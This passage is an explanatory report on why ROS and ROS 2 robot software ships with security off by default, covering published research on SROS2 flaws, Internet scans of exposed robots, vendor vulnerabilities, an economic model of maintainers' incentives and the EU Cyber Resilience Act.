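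Some names change while the robot is in use, because robots join and leave a fleet and some programs add a sequence number to their names to keep them unique. The usual solution is a wildcard, a pattern that covers many names. For example, a rule for `/robot_*/cmd_vel` covers the speed topics of every robot in a fleet, including robots added later, but it could also let one robot drive another. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called wildcards a "usable compromise" but noted that fixed permissions are less likely to introduce mistakes.

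A more thorough approach is for programmers to describe each node's topics when they write the node. Protyasha's tool *nodl_to_policy* turns these descriptions into access policies, which could include topics that a snapshot would miss. The tool relies on programmers to write the descriptions and keep them accurate, and its repository was last updated in October 2021.

### Flaws in a correctly secured system

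In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and analyzed it with a model checker, software that searches a system's possible states for violations of stated rules. They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly, but that an attacker controlled one robot in the fleet and had genuine credentials. They found four flaws in the three ROS 2 versions they examined.

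Two of the flaws let a robot keep permissions that the owner has withdrawn. The old permissions file still has a valid signature after the owner issues a new one, so a malicious robot can save a copy and present it later. It can also keep its old permissions by not restarting its programs, because DDS reads the permissions only when a participant starts.

The other two reveal information. By default, SROS2 signed certain DDS messages but did not encrypt them, so a robot could learn which programs used which topics. Goerke and colleagues had also found readable node and topic names. The permissions files were readable too, and many in the official examples listed far more than the robot needed to know. A real fleet set up with copies of those examples would have had the same problem.

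Deng and colleagues then tried the attacks in simulation. At an airport, a cleaning robot received new permissions each time it moved to another zone. It kept its old permission files, so it could still operate the automatic doors in every zone it had cleaned, and it closed them in front of other robots. On a campus, a delivery robot sent false positions for another robot more often than that robot sent its real ones. The central planner calculated the other robot's route from the wrong place, and that robot drove into obstacles. In a clinic, the researchers used the information leak to record each robot's position every minute and infer its task.

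They repeated the tests with three physical TurtleBot3 robots doing a warehouse task. Robots that received false routes crashed into walls and each other when their own obstacle avoidance was off. When it was on, they stopped, which prevented the collisions but still disrupted the task.

Open Robotics acknowledged the findings. According to the paper's abstract, the latest SROS2 version implemented the suggested mitigation. According to the body, however, the maintainers had only added instructions for revoking certificates by hand to the development version, and there was no complete, automatic solution. Other developers had written patches for the unencrypted messages, but these had not been merged into ROS 2 at the time. Deng and colleagues offered a Python library with a different encryption scheme, arguing that fixing each flaw separately would require tedious changes to ROS 2's code.

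These attacks require a robot that already belongs to the fleet, and the false routes and closed doors also require permissions that the robot once legitimately held. The visitor's laptop isn't part of the fleet and has no such permissions, so switching on SROS2 would still keep it from driving the robot. The flaws matter most where several companies' robots share a building, or where an attacker has already broken into one robot.

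Untrusted software on a single robot raises a similar problem. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers. They showed that a malicious package could start a new node without its parent's restrictions, and that the new node could use another enclave's files if the attacker had obtained them. The ROS 2 team acknowledged these reports and discussed them at a management meeting.

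Their finding about mixed systems matters for retrofits because many projects still run some ROS 1 programs and connect them to ROS 2 through a bridge, which copies messages between matching topics. The ROS 1 side has no identity checks, so a program there can publish a message and the bridge, which has valid ROS 2 credentials, will pass it to a protected topic. A company that moves its robot to ROS 2 one program at a time therefore cannot rely on SROS2 until it removes the bridge or protects the ROS 1 side another way.

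### Zenoh and the default discovery range

ROS 2 users can now avoid DDS by choosing Zenoh, a newer alternative that has the highest level of support in Lyrical Luth, although eProsima's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS* confirms that Fast DDS remains the default. Users must still set up security themselves. Zenoh uses a router, a separate program that helps nodes find each other, and the router needs its own keys and certificates. The user creates them with SROS2, runs another tool to convert the keystore and policies into Zenoh's configuration files, and then tells the router where to find its file. A new installation has no such keys, so it very probably starts out as open as DDS does. Certificates from SROS2 can serve both systems, and Blanco Romero (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Security in ROS 2*, used them for mutual authentication over Zenoh.

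The ROS 2 developers have also considered a simpler protection that needs no certificates. According to ROS 2's *Improved Dynamic Discovery*, a ROS 2 program looks by default for every other program on the same subnet, the part of a local network that its machine shares directly with others. Users can set `ROS_AUTOMATIC_DISCOVERY_RANGE` to `LOCALHOST` to limit the search to their own computer. With this setting, a student with one laptop would lose nothing, and two students in the same classroom would no longer move each other's robots by accident.

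This would be a weaker barrier than authentication. *Proposed changes to how ROS performs discovery of nodes*, the plan behind the setting, also lets a user list the address of a specific machine to contact. Only one of the two machines has to list the other, so that an engineer can reach a robot without changing the robot's configuration. An intruder who knew the robot's address could presumably do the same.

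The developers intend to change the default. ROS 2's programmer documentation, *Function rcl_get_automatic_discovery_range*, states that future versions should use `LOCALHOST`. They tried this for the 2023 release, Iron, but could not get all their tests to pass. In the forum thread *Proposal : Restrict DDS to localhost by default*, a developer explained that someone would have to work out which combinations failed and whether they could be fixed. The core team was unlikely to have time before the next release because it was already moving to a new version of Ubuntu and adding Zenoh. Later, a user whose organization has its developers set the variable by hand asked for the change to be made in Lyrical Luth, but the documentation for that release still gives the whole subnet as the default.

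## What deployed robots did: Internet scans, surveys and product flaws

ROS is free to download, and nobody keeps a register of the robots that run it or of their security settings. Scans for exposed hosts, which are machines whose services respond to anyone on the public Internet, provide the closest thing to a count. ROS 1 is easy to scan for because its master normally listens on port 11311 and responds to any machine that connects.

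### Exposed ROS masters in 2017–18 and 2023

For *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, the researchers ran three scans between December 2017 and January 2018. Each covered about 3.7 billion addresses and took seven weekdays, which kept the traffic to any one network low. They narrowed the candidates in four stages:

1. They used ZMap, a tool for scanning the whole Internet, to find machines that accepted connections on port 11311.
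2. They tried a second port that is normally closed and dropped any machine that answered there too, because some networks answer on every port to deter scanners.
3. They sent an ordinary web request, to which a ROS master replies with a particular error code.
4. They sent ROS commands only to the machines that remained, and asked only for basic information such as the names of topics, services and settings.

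The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 masters, not all of which were robots. In the first scan, 37 masters showed signs of a simulator and another 37 had nothing running on them. Only 19 had topics for both sensors and moving parts without any sign of a simulator. These categories are approximate because the researchers classified the masters by names alone and did not open camera feeds or move anything without permission. One unusual find appeared to be an experiment in which a magnet moved a dummy fly among real fruit flies.

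Chen, Der and colleagues followed the same general procedure for three scans between September and November 2023, reported in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*. The table compares the two sets of results. The numbers on and off research networks are estimates from the published averages and percentages.

| | 2017–18 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed masters in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
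| Average per scan | 123 | 194 |
| Share on research networks | Over 70% | About 35% |
| Estimated number on research networks | 86 | 68 |
| Estimated number elsewhere | 37 | 126 |
| Average number showing a simulator | 30 | 31 |
| Average number of cleaning robots | 0 | 57 |

The average rose by nearly 60%, and all of the growth was outside research networks. Cleaning robots account for most of the growth. Without them, the 2023 scans would have found 146, 131 and 135 masters, only slightly more than the scans found six years earlier.

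Chen and colleagues recognized the cleaning robots by machine names and by labels such as `clean_the_room`. Between five and nine per scan appeared to be vacuum cleaners from the brand ILIFE. Most of the others had the machine name Rockchip or TinaLinux, names that do not identify the seller. In 2017 a typical exposed master belonged to someone who had chosen to install ROS, but a person who buys a vacuum cleaner has no reason to know that it contains ROS or that ROS 1 accepts commands from anyone.

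The 2023 scans also found an average of ten autonomous vehicles and eight drones that were probably physical machines. The researchers classed every master without signs of a simulator as probably physical, so an idle master on a student's laptop would count too. In an average scan, 82 of the 194 masters fitted no particular type.

Exposure was often brief. The three 2023 scans together found 381 different hosts, of which 240 appeared only once and 61 appeared every time. A single scan therefore understates how many machines are exposed at some point in a year. Some of the 240 may be the same machine at a new address. The earlier team found one machine name at three addresses, in a university laboratory, on another network at the same university, and on a nearby home Internet provider's network. This looks very much like a laptop that a researcher carried between work and home.

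### Robots that the port scans miss

Home and office routers usually share one public address among several devices and block connections from outside. A robot behind such a router doesn't appear in a scan unless the router is configured to forward the master's port. The exposed vacuum cleaners presumably had no such barrier. Other units of the same models probably run the same open software on home networks, where Internet scans won't find them.

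Anyone already on the local network can still reach those robots. This kind of exposure is probably more common, and neither set of scans measured it.

Rosbridge, the gateway between ROS and the web, needs a separate scan because it uses a different port. In November 2017 the earlier team found only 15 installations, 11 of them on cloud companies' networks.

The largest gap in the count is ROS 2, which has no master and does not use port 11311. If a manufacturer moved a robot from ROS 1 to ROS 2 and left security off, the robot would disappear from the count without becoming any safer. Finding fewer masters in a future scan would therefore be weak evidence of better security. Nobody knows how many ROS 1 robots are in use, so the existing figures cannot be turned into a percentage. Two hundred exposed masters is a small number for such widely used software, but it does not measure how many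 robots would accept commands from a stranger in the same building.

### Scans for DDS

DDS discovery mostly stays within the local network, but many programs also answer a discovery message sent directly to their address, so researchers can scan the internet for them. Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues did this for a month in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* (2022). After removing the obvious honeypots, they had replies from 643 hosts in 34 countries. They had expected to find a couple of hosts exposed by mistake.

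Universities and research centres accounted for about 45% of the exposure, a smaller share than in the first ROS scans but still the largest. Fast DDS, the default in ROS 2, ran on 426 of the addresses. Some of these may not be robots, because companies also use Fast DDS in other systems, including air traffic control towers. Several of the exposed hosts were on a Swedish Internet provider's network and appeared to manage broadband equipment.

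The researchers did not probe the hosts further, since DDS often controls physical machinery and an unexpected message could have made something move. Even their single message had side effects, as 35 hosts never stopped replying to it.

Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, scanned for eight protocols over two weeks in December 2023. They found 708 hosts that answered DDS discovery messages. The two DDS scans covered different sets of ports, so the rise from 643 hosts to 708 may not reflect real growth.

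Neither figure shows how many hosts had DDS-Security enabled. Maggi and colleagues point out that discovery has to work even with DDS-Security on, so a secured program can reply to a scanner and still refuse to exchange data. Yaben and colleagues classed all 708 hosts as vulnerable, but their definition covered outdated software and the disclosure of sensitive information as well as missing authentication or encryption. DDS discovery alone can reveal internal network addresses, so a host could plausibly be classed as vulnerable even if its authentication worked properly.

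The DDS scans do show that the assumption of a closed network fails for DDS as well as for ROS 1.

### Honeypots and the evidence of attacks

In November and December 2023, Chen and colleagues ran 38 honeypots on rented cloud servers around the world to find out whether anyone was looking for exposed robots. Each honeypot ran the talker and listener from the ROS tutorials in both ROS 1 and ROS 2.

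The honeypots received just over 4,000 packets, fewer than three per honeypot per day. None of the traffic to the ROS 1 port was in the format a ROS master understands. More than 400 packets were probes for Windows remote desktop services, and others were common attacks on web servers. The senders were evidently trying every port they could find and had no particular interest in robots.

Some senders were deliberately looking for DDS on the ROS 2 ports. Most of the packets came from Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, and were genuine DDS discovery messages. Another came from the Technical University of Denmark, and Chen and colleagues could not work out its purpose. Yaben and colleagues, who work at that university, were scanning for DDS in the same month, so the packet probably came from their project. Chen and colleagues judged none of the ROS scanning to be malicious.

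During the 2017–18 scans, the researchers left one machine listening on port 11311, and the only connection it logged was their own. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*, the team's public page, reported no known attacks on ROS outside research.

This is mildly reassuring, but two months of traffic to cloud servers is limited evidence. An attacker looking for a robot would have found only a demonstration program that prints text. Attackers could also have avoided the honeypots, because Shodan's public search lets anyone find exposed DDS hosts without sending them a packet. And a honeypot on the Internet cannot detect an attack by someone inside a warehouse.

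For maintainers weighing a change to the default, there was therefore hardly any evidence of harm to point to in 2023.

### The robot security survey

The main source on what owners intended, which the scans don't measure, is an online survey by Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the Austrian institute Joanneum Research. They presented the first results at a conference in Bilbao in 2019, according to the forum thread *Robot Security Survey updates and first results*. At that point they had 43 responses, about a third from universities and 17% from robot manufacturers.

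About 73% of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots. The same percentage said their organizations were willing to invest, but only 26% had done so that year, or about eleven organizations in a sample of 43.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports 52 responses to the survey but gives the same 73% and 26%. Either the nine later responses did not change the percentages, or Mayoral-Vilches reused those from the first analysis.

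Most respondents still relied on the closed network that the designers of ROS had assumed. Around half used firewalls or similar measures at the edge of the network, and 48% divided their networks into separate zones. Only 36% protected individual robots, and 26% audited the security of their networks.

Respondents rated the difficulty of setting up security at 6.6 out of 10 for ROS 1 and 5 for ROS 2. This supports the view that SROS2 was an improvement, though respondents still found setup moderately difficult.

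These numbers are rough. The participants were volunteers, recruited at least partly through the ROS forum, and people who answer a survey about robot security probably care about it more than most. If so, the true level of investment is lower than 26%. On the other hand, Alias Robotics sells robot security and benefits from a finding that companies spend too little on it. "Not enough" is also an opinion, and few people in any industry would say they had spent too much.

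An earlier survey of industrial robot experts, cited in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, found that 76% had never had a professional security assessment. This gives some independent support to the later survey, in which 74% did no network audits. A smaller poll at a ROS-Industrial conference in December 2020 found that 93% of respondents knew their robots could be attacked, and that they too concentrated their defences at the edge of the network.

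Just over half of the 2019 respondents had found weaknesses in their own robots, most often exposed network services, physical weaknesses and firmware problems. Only 9% had seen or suspected an attack. An owner could know about an open port for years without being harmed by it, which may explain some of the gap between willingness to invest and actual spending.

### MiR's warehouse robots

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses. In 2020, researchers connected with Alias Robotics published a series of flaws in them under CVE numbers, the public identifiers for reported security flaws. Two of the flaws came directly from ROS 1:

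- **CVE-2020-10271:** The robot made its internal ROS system available on all of its network connections, wired and wireless.
- **CVE-2020-10272:** ROS did not check who was connecting.

The second flaw is the ROS 1 default in a commercial product. The first flaw made it dangerous, because a stranger would have had much more trouble reaching the master if MiR had restricted ROS to the robot's internal network.

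Anyone who plugged a cable into one of the robot's open ports could reach ROS directly. Wireless access required another flaw, CVE-2020-10269, a fixed password on the robot's access point. Because MiR had built the robot's operation around ROS, an intruder could take control of the whole robot.

vmayoral, in *CVE-2020-10271*, a recorded demonstration that is apparently by Mayoral-Vilches himself, blamed the exposure on "a bad set up" that proper configuration could mitigate. This puts the responsibility on MiR, and fairly so, because the company knew its robots would work on customers' networks. But the same description notes that MiR was using the default ROS packages, so leaving the robot exposed required no decision at all.

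Mayoral-Vilches found that the publicly recorded MiR flaws had no fix and that some had been open for more than a year. He attributed this to "inactivity from the manufacturers", meaning MiR and its sister company Universal Robots. His group blocked one of the flaws by fitting an ordinary hardware firewall inside a MiR robot, without changing the firmware. Customers could therefore partly protect themselves, although few warehouse managers will want to open up a robot and install a firewall.

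This account comes from the person who found the flaws and had an interest in publicizing them, and MiR may have disagreed with it. Slow repairs were not unusual in the industry, however. In the same data, the robot manufacturer ABB took more than four years on average to fix a flaw, though it fixed one within 14 days of disclosure.

### Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots

The problem persisted after the move from ROS 1 to DDS, as robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree show. According to *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, published in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 26 February 2026, several firmware versions of Unitree's Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, had no DDS authentication or authorization on a topic that accepts new programs for the robot.

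Anyone on the same network could therefore send the robot a program. It would run with full control of the robot's computer once somebody pressed a particular button on the controller, and it would still be there after a restart. *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE*, published by the security company VulnCheck, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. The score is not higher partly because the attack requires the button press.

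The robot used Cyclone DDS in the default domain, and the affected topic has the `rt/` prefix that ROS 2 uses for topics, so Unitree had at least designed the robot to work with ROS 2. DDS-Security was nearly ten years old by then.

The NVD entry links to a researcher's account, a Unitree shop page and VulnCheck's advisory. It had no link to a fix or security notice from Unitree when NVD last changed it, on 12 March 2026. Unitree may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, but an owner who checked the public record would not have known which version was safe.

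The G1 EDU, a humanoid robot for research and education, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-76639. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* describes a gateway that passed messages from the network into DDS without checking who had sent them. Two further weaknesses, in how the robot stored a key and handled uploaded files, let an intruder who could send messages run commands with full control of the computer. This attack also required being on the same network, but nobody had to press a button, and VulnCheck scored it 8.7. The advisory covers firmware up to version 1.5.2 and lists no corrected version.

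DDS-Security with sensible permissions would have blocked a stranger's program on the Go2. It might not have helped on the G1, because the gateway, like a bridge between ROS 1 and ROS 2, would have had valid credentials and could have passed on a stranger's messages. To prevent that, the gateway needed its own login.

More people may be "on the same network" as a robot than its owner expects. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, describes a tunnelling service, revealed in 2025, that kept Unitree robots connected to the manufacturer's servers without their operators' knowledge. Anyone who gained control of such a tunnel could reach a robot from far outside the building. Sabouri also reports that Unitree had used the same credentials across whole fleets, so credentials taken from one robot could work on others.

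### Manufacturers that ship with protection on

The closest counterexample is Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Sabouri, who relied on public documents and did not test the robots, reports that each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, so stealing the keys from one does not give access to the others. This shows that a company can sell robots with individual credentials. It is weak evidence about DDS-Security, though, since a manufacturer can protect the link to an operator in other ways.

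We found no manufacturer that publicly says it ships robots with DDS-Security on. Some may do so without advertising it, particularly in defence, where companies rarely publish their settings. We also found no census of SROS2 use.

The MiR and Unitree cases show that open defaults reached paying customers in both generations of the software. They do not show how common this is, because vulnerability databases list products with missing authentication but not robots that shipped with authentication working.

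In the 2019 survey, only 36% of respondents protected individual robots by any method. The share using SROS2 was presumably no higher than that, and probably much lower, since many respondents were still on ROS 1. The survey doesn't cover robots sold since then.

Maggi and colleagues also spoke to developers in air traffic control and autonomous driving, who confirmed that time-critical systems need stripped-down versions of DDS to meet their deadlines. The researchers concluded that the overhead of DDS-Security is unacceptable in some of these systems. So at least some engineers leave it out after considering it.

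A partial census of secured robots would be feasible. Mayoral Vilches, Olalde Mendia and colleagues (2018), in *aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots*, built a scanner that could recognize SROS nodes on ROS 1 by reading the certificate each node presents before it refuses an unauthorized connection. DDS-Security also sends some details unencrypted while two programs authenticate each other, so a similar tool could probably identify the secured hosts among the hundreds that answer DDS discovery messages. The census would probably still understate the use of SROS2, because owners careful enough to turn it on are less likely to leave a robot on the public Internet.

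## Why maintainers, manufacturers and users leave the default open

In the 2019 survey, most participants thought they had spent too little on protecting their robots. ROS 2 already came with free protection they could switch on, but its default stayed open, in large part because the maintainers would bear the burden of closing it while most of the benefit would go to people they never meet.

### What each party gains and pays

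| | Open default | Closed default |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Tutorials work at once, with occasional criticism and vulnerability reports | Broken tutorials and tests, more support requests, some lost users |
| Manufacturers | No keys to manage, but urgent repairs and bad publicity if someone exposes the flaw | Certificates for every robot and longer testing, but fewer emergencies |
| Users | Quick set-up and a cheaper robot, but most of the stoppages, damage and stolen data | A higher price and harder debugging, but fewer break-ins |
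| Bystanders | A risk of injury and lost privacy | Less of both |

If the maintainers made certificates compulsory, the talker and listener demonstration would grow from two commands to thirteen on release day, and every course and video that shows the short version would be out of date. Some newcomers would ask for help on the forum and others would give up. ROS 2's maintainers had a particular reason to worry about this, because many potential users already had ROS 1 running, and the extra setup would hardly have encouraged them to switch. Portugal, Rocha and Castilho (2024), in *Inquiring the robot operating system community on the state of adoption*, surveyed more than 100 ROS users and described adoption of ROS 2 as still low, especially in universities. Developers had been making more changes to ROS 2 than to ROS 1 since March 2021, but users had been much slower to move.

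Manufacturers are better placed to act, since they know where their robots will work and can switch on security without waiting for anyone upstream. But for them, too, the problems security causes are easier to see than its benefits. A customer will phone to complain if a missing permission stops a delivery robot from opening a lift, but usually nobody notices if the robot accepts commands from strangers. Buyers also can't easily compare robots on security. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) names this lack of information as one of the two main problems it addresses. A company that spends money on certificates may therefore lose the sale to a cheaper rival.

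The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, found that 51% of manufacturers relied passively on upstream projects for security fixes, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026). The designers of ROS reportedly left security to end users, so maintainers and those who use their software may each expect the other to secure it.

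A manufacturer that wants a fix the maintainers haven't adopted can keep a private fork of the software. The average organization in the OpenSSF survey had 86 private forks and spent $258,000 in labour on them per release cycle, or about $3,000 per fork. A manufacturer can switch on SROS2 without a fork, but needs one to apply an unmerged patch for a flaw in SROS2.

A graduate student working alone with a robot chooses the setting and is also the person most likely to get hurt. In a warehouse, the manufacturer chooses the setting, the warehouse company chooses the robot, and the worker who walks in front of it has no say in either.

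### A small model of the maintainer's choice

If a maintainer looks only at its own costs, it closes the default only when

s × N × f × d × L > M

where:

- **N** is the number of deployments.
- **f** is the share of deployments that never change the default.
- **d** is how much closing the default lowers a deployment's probability of compromise in a year.
- **L** is the average loss per compromise, counting everyone who is harmed.
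- **s** is the share of that loss that the maintainer bears.
- **M** is the maintainer's yearly cost of closing the default and keeping it closed.

Multiplying N by f excludes the owners who would have switched security on anyway. Multiplying the result by d gives the number of compromises avoided each year, and multiplying that by L converts it into money.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 50,000 deployments and 80% never change the default, so a closed default would protect 40,000 more. If it lowers each one's yearly probability of compromise by 0.001, it prevents 40 compromises a year. At $20,000 each, that saves $800,000. Closing the default costs the maintainer $300,000 a year, mostly in engineers' time.

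With s = 1, the maintainer bears the whole loss, so it closes the default, spending $300,000 to save $800,000. A company that wrote the software, ran every robot itself and compensated anyone the robots hurt would be in roughly this position.

With s = 0.001, the maintainer would save only $800 by closing the default, so it leaves the default open, even though the robots and the attackers are the same as before. With the other numbers fixed, there would have to be 18.75 million deployments before the maintainer closed it.

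The real value of s for ROS 2 is unknown but probably small. ROS 2's Apache licence disclaims liability for damage, and a hospital with a compromised robot would complain to the manufacturer first. But maintainers care about their reputation and people's safety, which in effect raises s. Without those concerns, SROS2 would probably not exist.

The most uncertain number is d. The 2023 honeypots recorded no ROS scanning that the researchers considered malicious, so d may have been very low for robots on the public Internet. If d were 0.0001 in the example, the total saving would be $80,000, and even a maintainer who bore every loss would leave the default open.

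The inequality also omits what a closed default costs everyone downstream. If certificates cost each of the 40,000 newly protected deployments $50 a year, the $2 million total would exceed the $800,000 saved, and closing the default would make people worse off overall. If the average loss were $100,000, because some compromises caused serious injuries, closing it would save $4 million and be worthwhile again. An open default is therefore not proof of negligence. The argument for closing it is strongest where protection is cheap to run or the machine can hurt someone.

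### How often people keep a default

Experiments on defaults give some idea of how large f might be. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A summary from Columbia Business School, where some of the researchers worked, gives the average effect as 27 percent for a choice between two options, which would fit a rise from about 37% of people choosing an option to about 63%. The effect varied widely between studies.

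*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes two of the best-known results. When a company enrolled new employees in a pension plan unless they objected, 86% took part, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Most were evidently willing to donate, and the opt-in default kept many from agreeing. According to the same article, recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

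The robot survey showed a similar gap between willingness to invest in security and actual investment. The default can explain only part of that gap, because investing, unlike ticking a box, costs money.

These experiments apply only roughly to engineers. Engineers read documentation and change settings for a living, and a company has more at stake than someone filling in a form, so defaults might influence them less. But changing the default is much harder in ROS 2 than in a pension plan, because an engineer has to create keys, write permissions and test the robot again, while an employee only has to sign a form. The second difference is probably larger. Since about two-thirds of the survey's participants did not protect individual robots, the 80% in the example above is plausible, but it is still a guess.

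### Who does the security work on ROS

There seems to be no public figure for spending on ROS security. Most of the people who have worked on it came from universities or from companies with a related business, such as Canonical, eProsima and Alias Robotics. These companies have good reasons to contribute, but none of them needs the default to be closed. A robot security company may even get more work while the default is open.

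The list of security threads on the Open Robotics forum is a rough indication of how much attention the subject gets. It includes six notices for meetings of the ROS 2 security working group in the first four months of 2020, one for a breakout meeting in January 2021, and none after that. Eleven of the listed threads had their latest post in 2020, seven in 2021, and no more than four in any later year. The 2026 threads include a security advisory for a robot simulator and a proposed tool for monitoring DDS traffic.

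The decline is consistent with the stalled plan to limit discovery to the local machine by default. It doesn't prove that the group stopped meeting, because the group could have moved its announcements to a calendar or a chat channel. In the model, a staff shortage increases M because any hour spent on the default has to come from another part of the release.

### The dispute over 83 vulnerability records

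Vulnerability reports are one of the few ways that downstream harm affects maintainers. A public CVE record embarrasses the project and takes up its developers' time, so it raises s a little. In 2024, however, ROS developers had to deal with a large batch of reports with little evidence of harm.

On a public security mailing list, Mark Esler of Canonical objected that 83 CVE records credited to Yash Patel and Parag Rughani, two researchers in India, had vague descriptions and came with no evidence (Esler, 2024, *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)*). MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, had assigned the numbers. One record claimed a critical flaw in an old ROS 1 release when used with Python 3, which that release did not support. Three cited a paper whose more technical part was based on a ROS 2 beginner tutorial. Some promised a security update from the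 ROS 2 team, but ROS 2's core developers said that nobody had contacted them and that the flaws were probably not real.

Patel (2024) replied that the findings came from laboratory attacks on actual robots. He said the descriptions were vague because the full papers had not yet appeared, and he offered to ask for the records to be withdrawn if people remained unconvinced. He also pointed out that companies still use ROS versions the developers no longer support, which is a legitimate reason to study those versions. Esler asked for working demonstrations and referred him to the ROS 2 disclosure policy, which Patel agreed to follow.

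By then the records had already spread. In February 2024, the US standards agency NIST had rated one of them, NVD's *CVE-2023-51202*, as easy to exploit over a network without a password and high-impact on every measure, which gives a score of 9.8 out of 10, above the scores for the Unitree robots. The record later gained a note that several parties disputed it. MITRE eventually withdrew another, NVD's *CVE-2023-33565*, because there was "not reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability.

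If checking each record took one hour, the batch would have taken two working weeks, not counting withdrawal requests and questions from worried users. The maintainers would have had to do this work whether their default was open or closed. The larger danger is probably that they start to distrust every report, including the next real one.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2024, covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply them with "a secure by default configuration" and protect them from unauthorized access, for example through authentication. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

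The Act also requires manufacturers to take care that outside components, explicitly including free open-source software, do not weaken their products. A company in MiR's position could no longer excuse an open robot by saying it used the default ROS packages.

The duty leaves some room for judgment. How it applies depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a company could reasonably keep ROS on an internal network behind a firewall and leave DDS-Security off. It can also agree on a different configuration with a business customer who orders a tailor-made product. This exception may matter in industrial robotics, where customers often want custom systems.

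The Act is much more lenient with maintainers. It creates a category of "open-source software stewards", organizations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The nonprofit behind ROS very probably qualifies. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in development. These duties don't require it to ship a closed default, and stewards are exempt from fines. Individual programmers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

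Some companies sell one edition of their software and give another away. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, such a company is a manufacturer for the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. Fermigier (2026) cautions in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the English and French texts define a steward differently and that neither supports this arrangement. He says it rests entirely on non-binding guidance, which the Commission could revise.

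In the model, the Act barely changes s for the maintainers. It puts more of the cost on manufacturers, who may or may not contribute money or code upstream in response. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. But an open default is a documented setting, and manufacturers can each switch on SROS2 in their own robots without writing a fix to share or changing the upstream default.

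OpenSSF thinks the cost of private forks may push companies to contribute upstream instead. As an open-source industry body, it would welcome that result, but the arithmetic is reasonable. In the invented example, fifty manufacturers could cover the maintainer's $300,000 for $6,000 each. However, each would save even more if the other 49 paid. In September 2026, Fermigier listed who pays maintainers among the Act's unresolved issues. The Act also allows voluntary security attestations for free software, which could give manufacturers something specific to pay for, but no such scheme existed yet.

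*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that the 2027 deadline still stood in early December 2026. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has already required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. These warnings could gradually provide the evidence of attacks on robots that has been missing so far. Technical standards are arriving late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others were in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Many companies also seem unprepared, since 66% of the people OpenSSF surveyed knew little or nothing about the Act.

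Robots sold before the deadline, including the exposed vacuum cleaners already in people's homes, are exempt from the secure-default duty unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty still covers them. Orrick notes that the exemption doesn't extend to new units of an old design, so manufacturers can't keep selling an open robot after the deadline.

### The switch-off command

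A closed default protects people only if they leave it closed. Suppose ROS 2 shipped with strict enforcement on. A student's first program would fail with an error about missing security files. Searching for the error would very likely turn up a one-line answer, `export ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE=false`, while setting up security would mean following the thirteen-command tutorial. Many students would paste the line into a start-up file and leave it there, and some of those files would probably end up in products.

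The experiments on defaults give little reason to expect users to keep a default that prevents their robot from running. A new employee can stay in a pension plan without doing anything and still do their job, but a user whose robot won't run has an immediate reason to change the setting.

If a share q of the newly protected deployments switch security off, the benefit in the model is multiplied by 1 − q. With q = 0.9, the $800,000 saving falls to $80,000, while the maintainer still has to deal with most of the broken tutorials and support requests. Some buyers would also wrongly assume their robots were protected because the software is "secure by default".

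Even so, somebody has to type a switch-off command, which gives it one advantage over an open default. A customer or auditor can search a product's files for the command, and a manufacturer that shipped it would struggle to tell a regulator that it never made a decision.

The value of q also depends on how much work the closed default creates. The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out, and manufacturers must explain how to turn them off. Its drafters presumably expected most people to leave the updates on, which is plausible because updates rarely get in the way on the first day. If ROS 2 limited discovery to the local machine, a student with one laptop would likewise see no error and have no reason to change the setting. An engineer with a separate robot would have to change one setting. Requiring certificates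 by default would interrupt both immediately, so maintainers would probably need to automate the creation of keys and permissions first to keep most users from turning the requirement off.

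## What happened when other shared software changed an insecure default

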